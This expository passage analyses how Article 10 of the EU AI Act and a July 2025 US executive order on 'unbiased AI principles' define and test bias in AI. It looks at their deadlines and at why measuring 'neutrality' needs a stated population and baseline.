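Governments have also begun to set requirements for bias in AI, and the relative definition gives a way to test them. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose, rather than simply unbiased. The data must also suit the people and the setting in which the system will operate. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure and represent, and look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

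Article 10 thus ties the population to the system's use and requires the developer to state the construct the data are meant to measure. A company could still have used cost to measure health need, but it would have had to write that assumption down, where a regulator could question it. The article doesn't specify how to combine conflicting views. If two groups of users disagree about which answer is better, a dataset that represents both meets the requirement no matter how the developer weighs their views. The article also sets no threshold for "sufficiently" representative.

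The duties are not yet in force. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amending regulation postponed them for standalone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, but left the data requirements unchanged. The deadline for other high-risk systems is August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time.

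In the United States, the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* set out two "unbiased AI principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not favour "ideological dogmas" (the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures.

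These principles apply to a model's answers, so a vendor could meet them with any training data. Truth-seeking has a usable target wherever there is a fact to check, such as the date of a battle, but neutrality has no such target because the order doesn't specify a population, a set of questions or a baseline. Suppose 60% of Americans take one side of a dispute and 40% take the other. A neutral model might give each side half the space, divide the space 60 to 40, or decline to take part. A model that gives each side exactly half is ten points off by the 60-40 standard.

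The order partly makes up for this by letting vendors disclose their ideological judgments through documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. A vendor could publish its own definition of neutrality, and an agency could check the model against it. But vendors may define neutrality differently, and an agency comparing two models would have to choose between the vendors' definitions before it could say which model was less biased.
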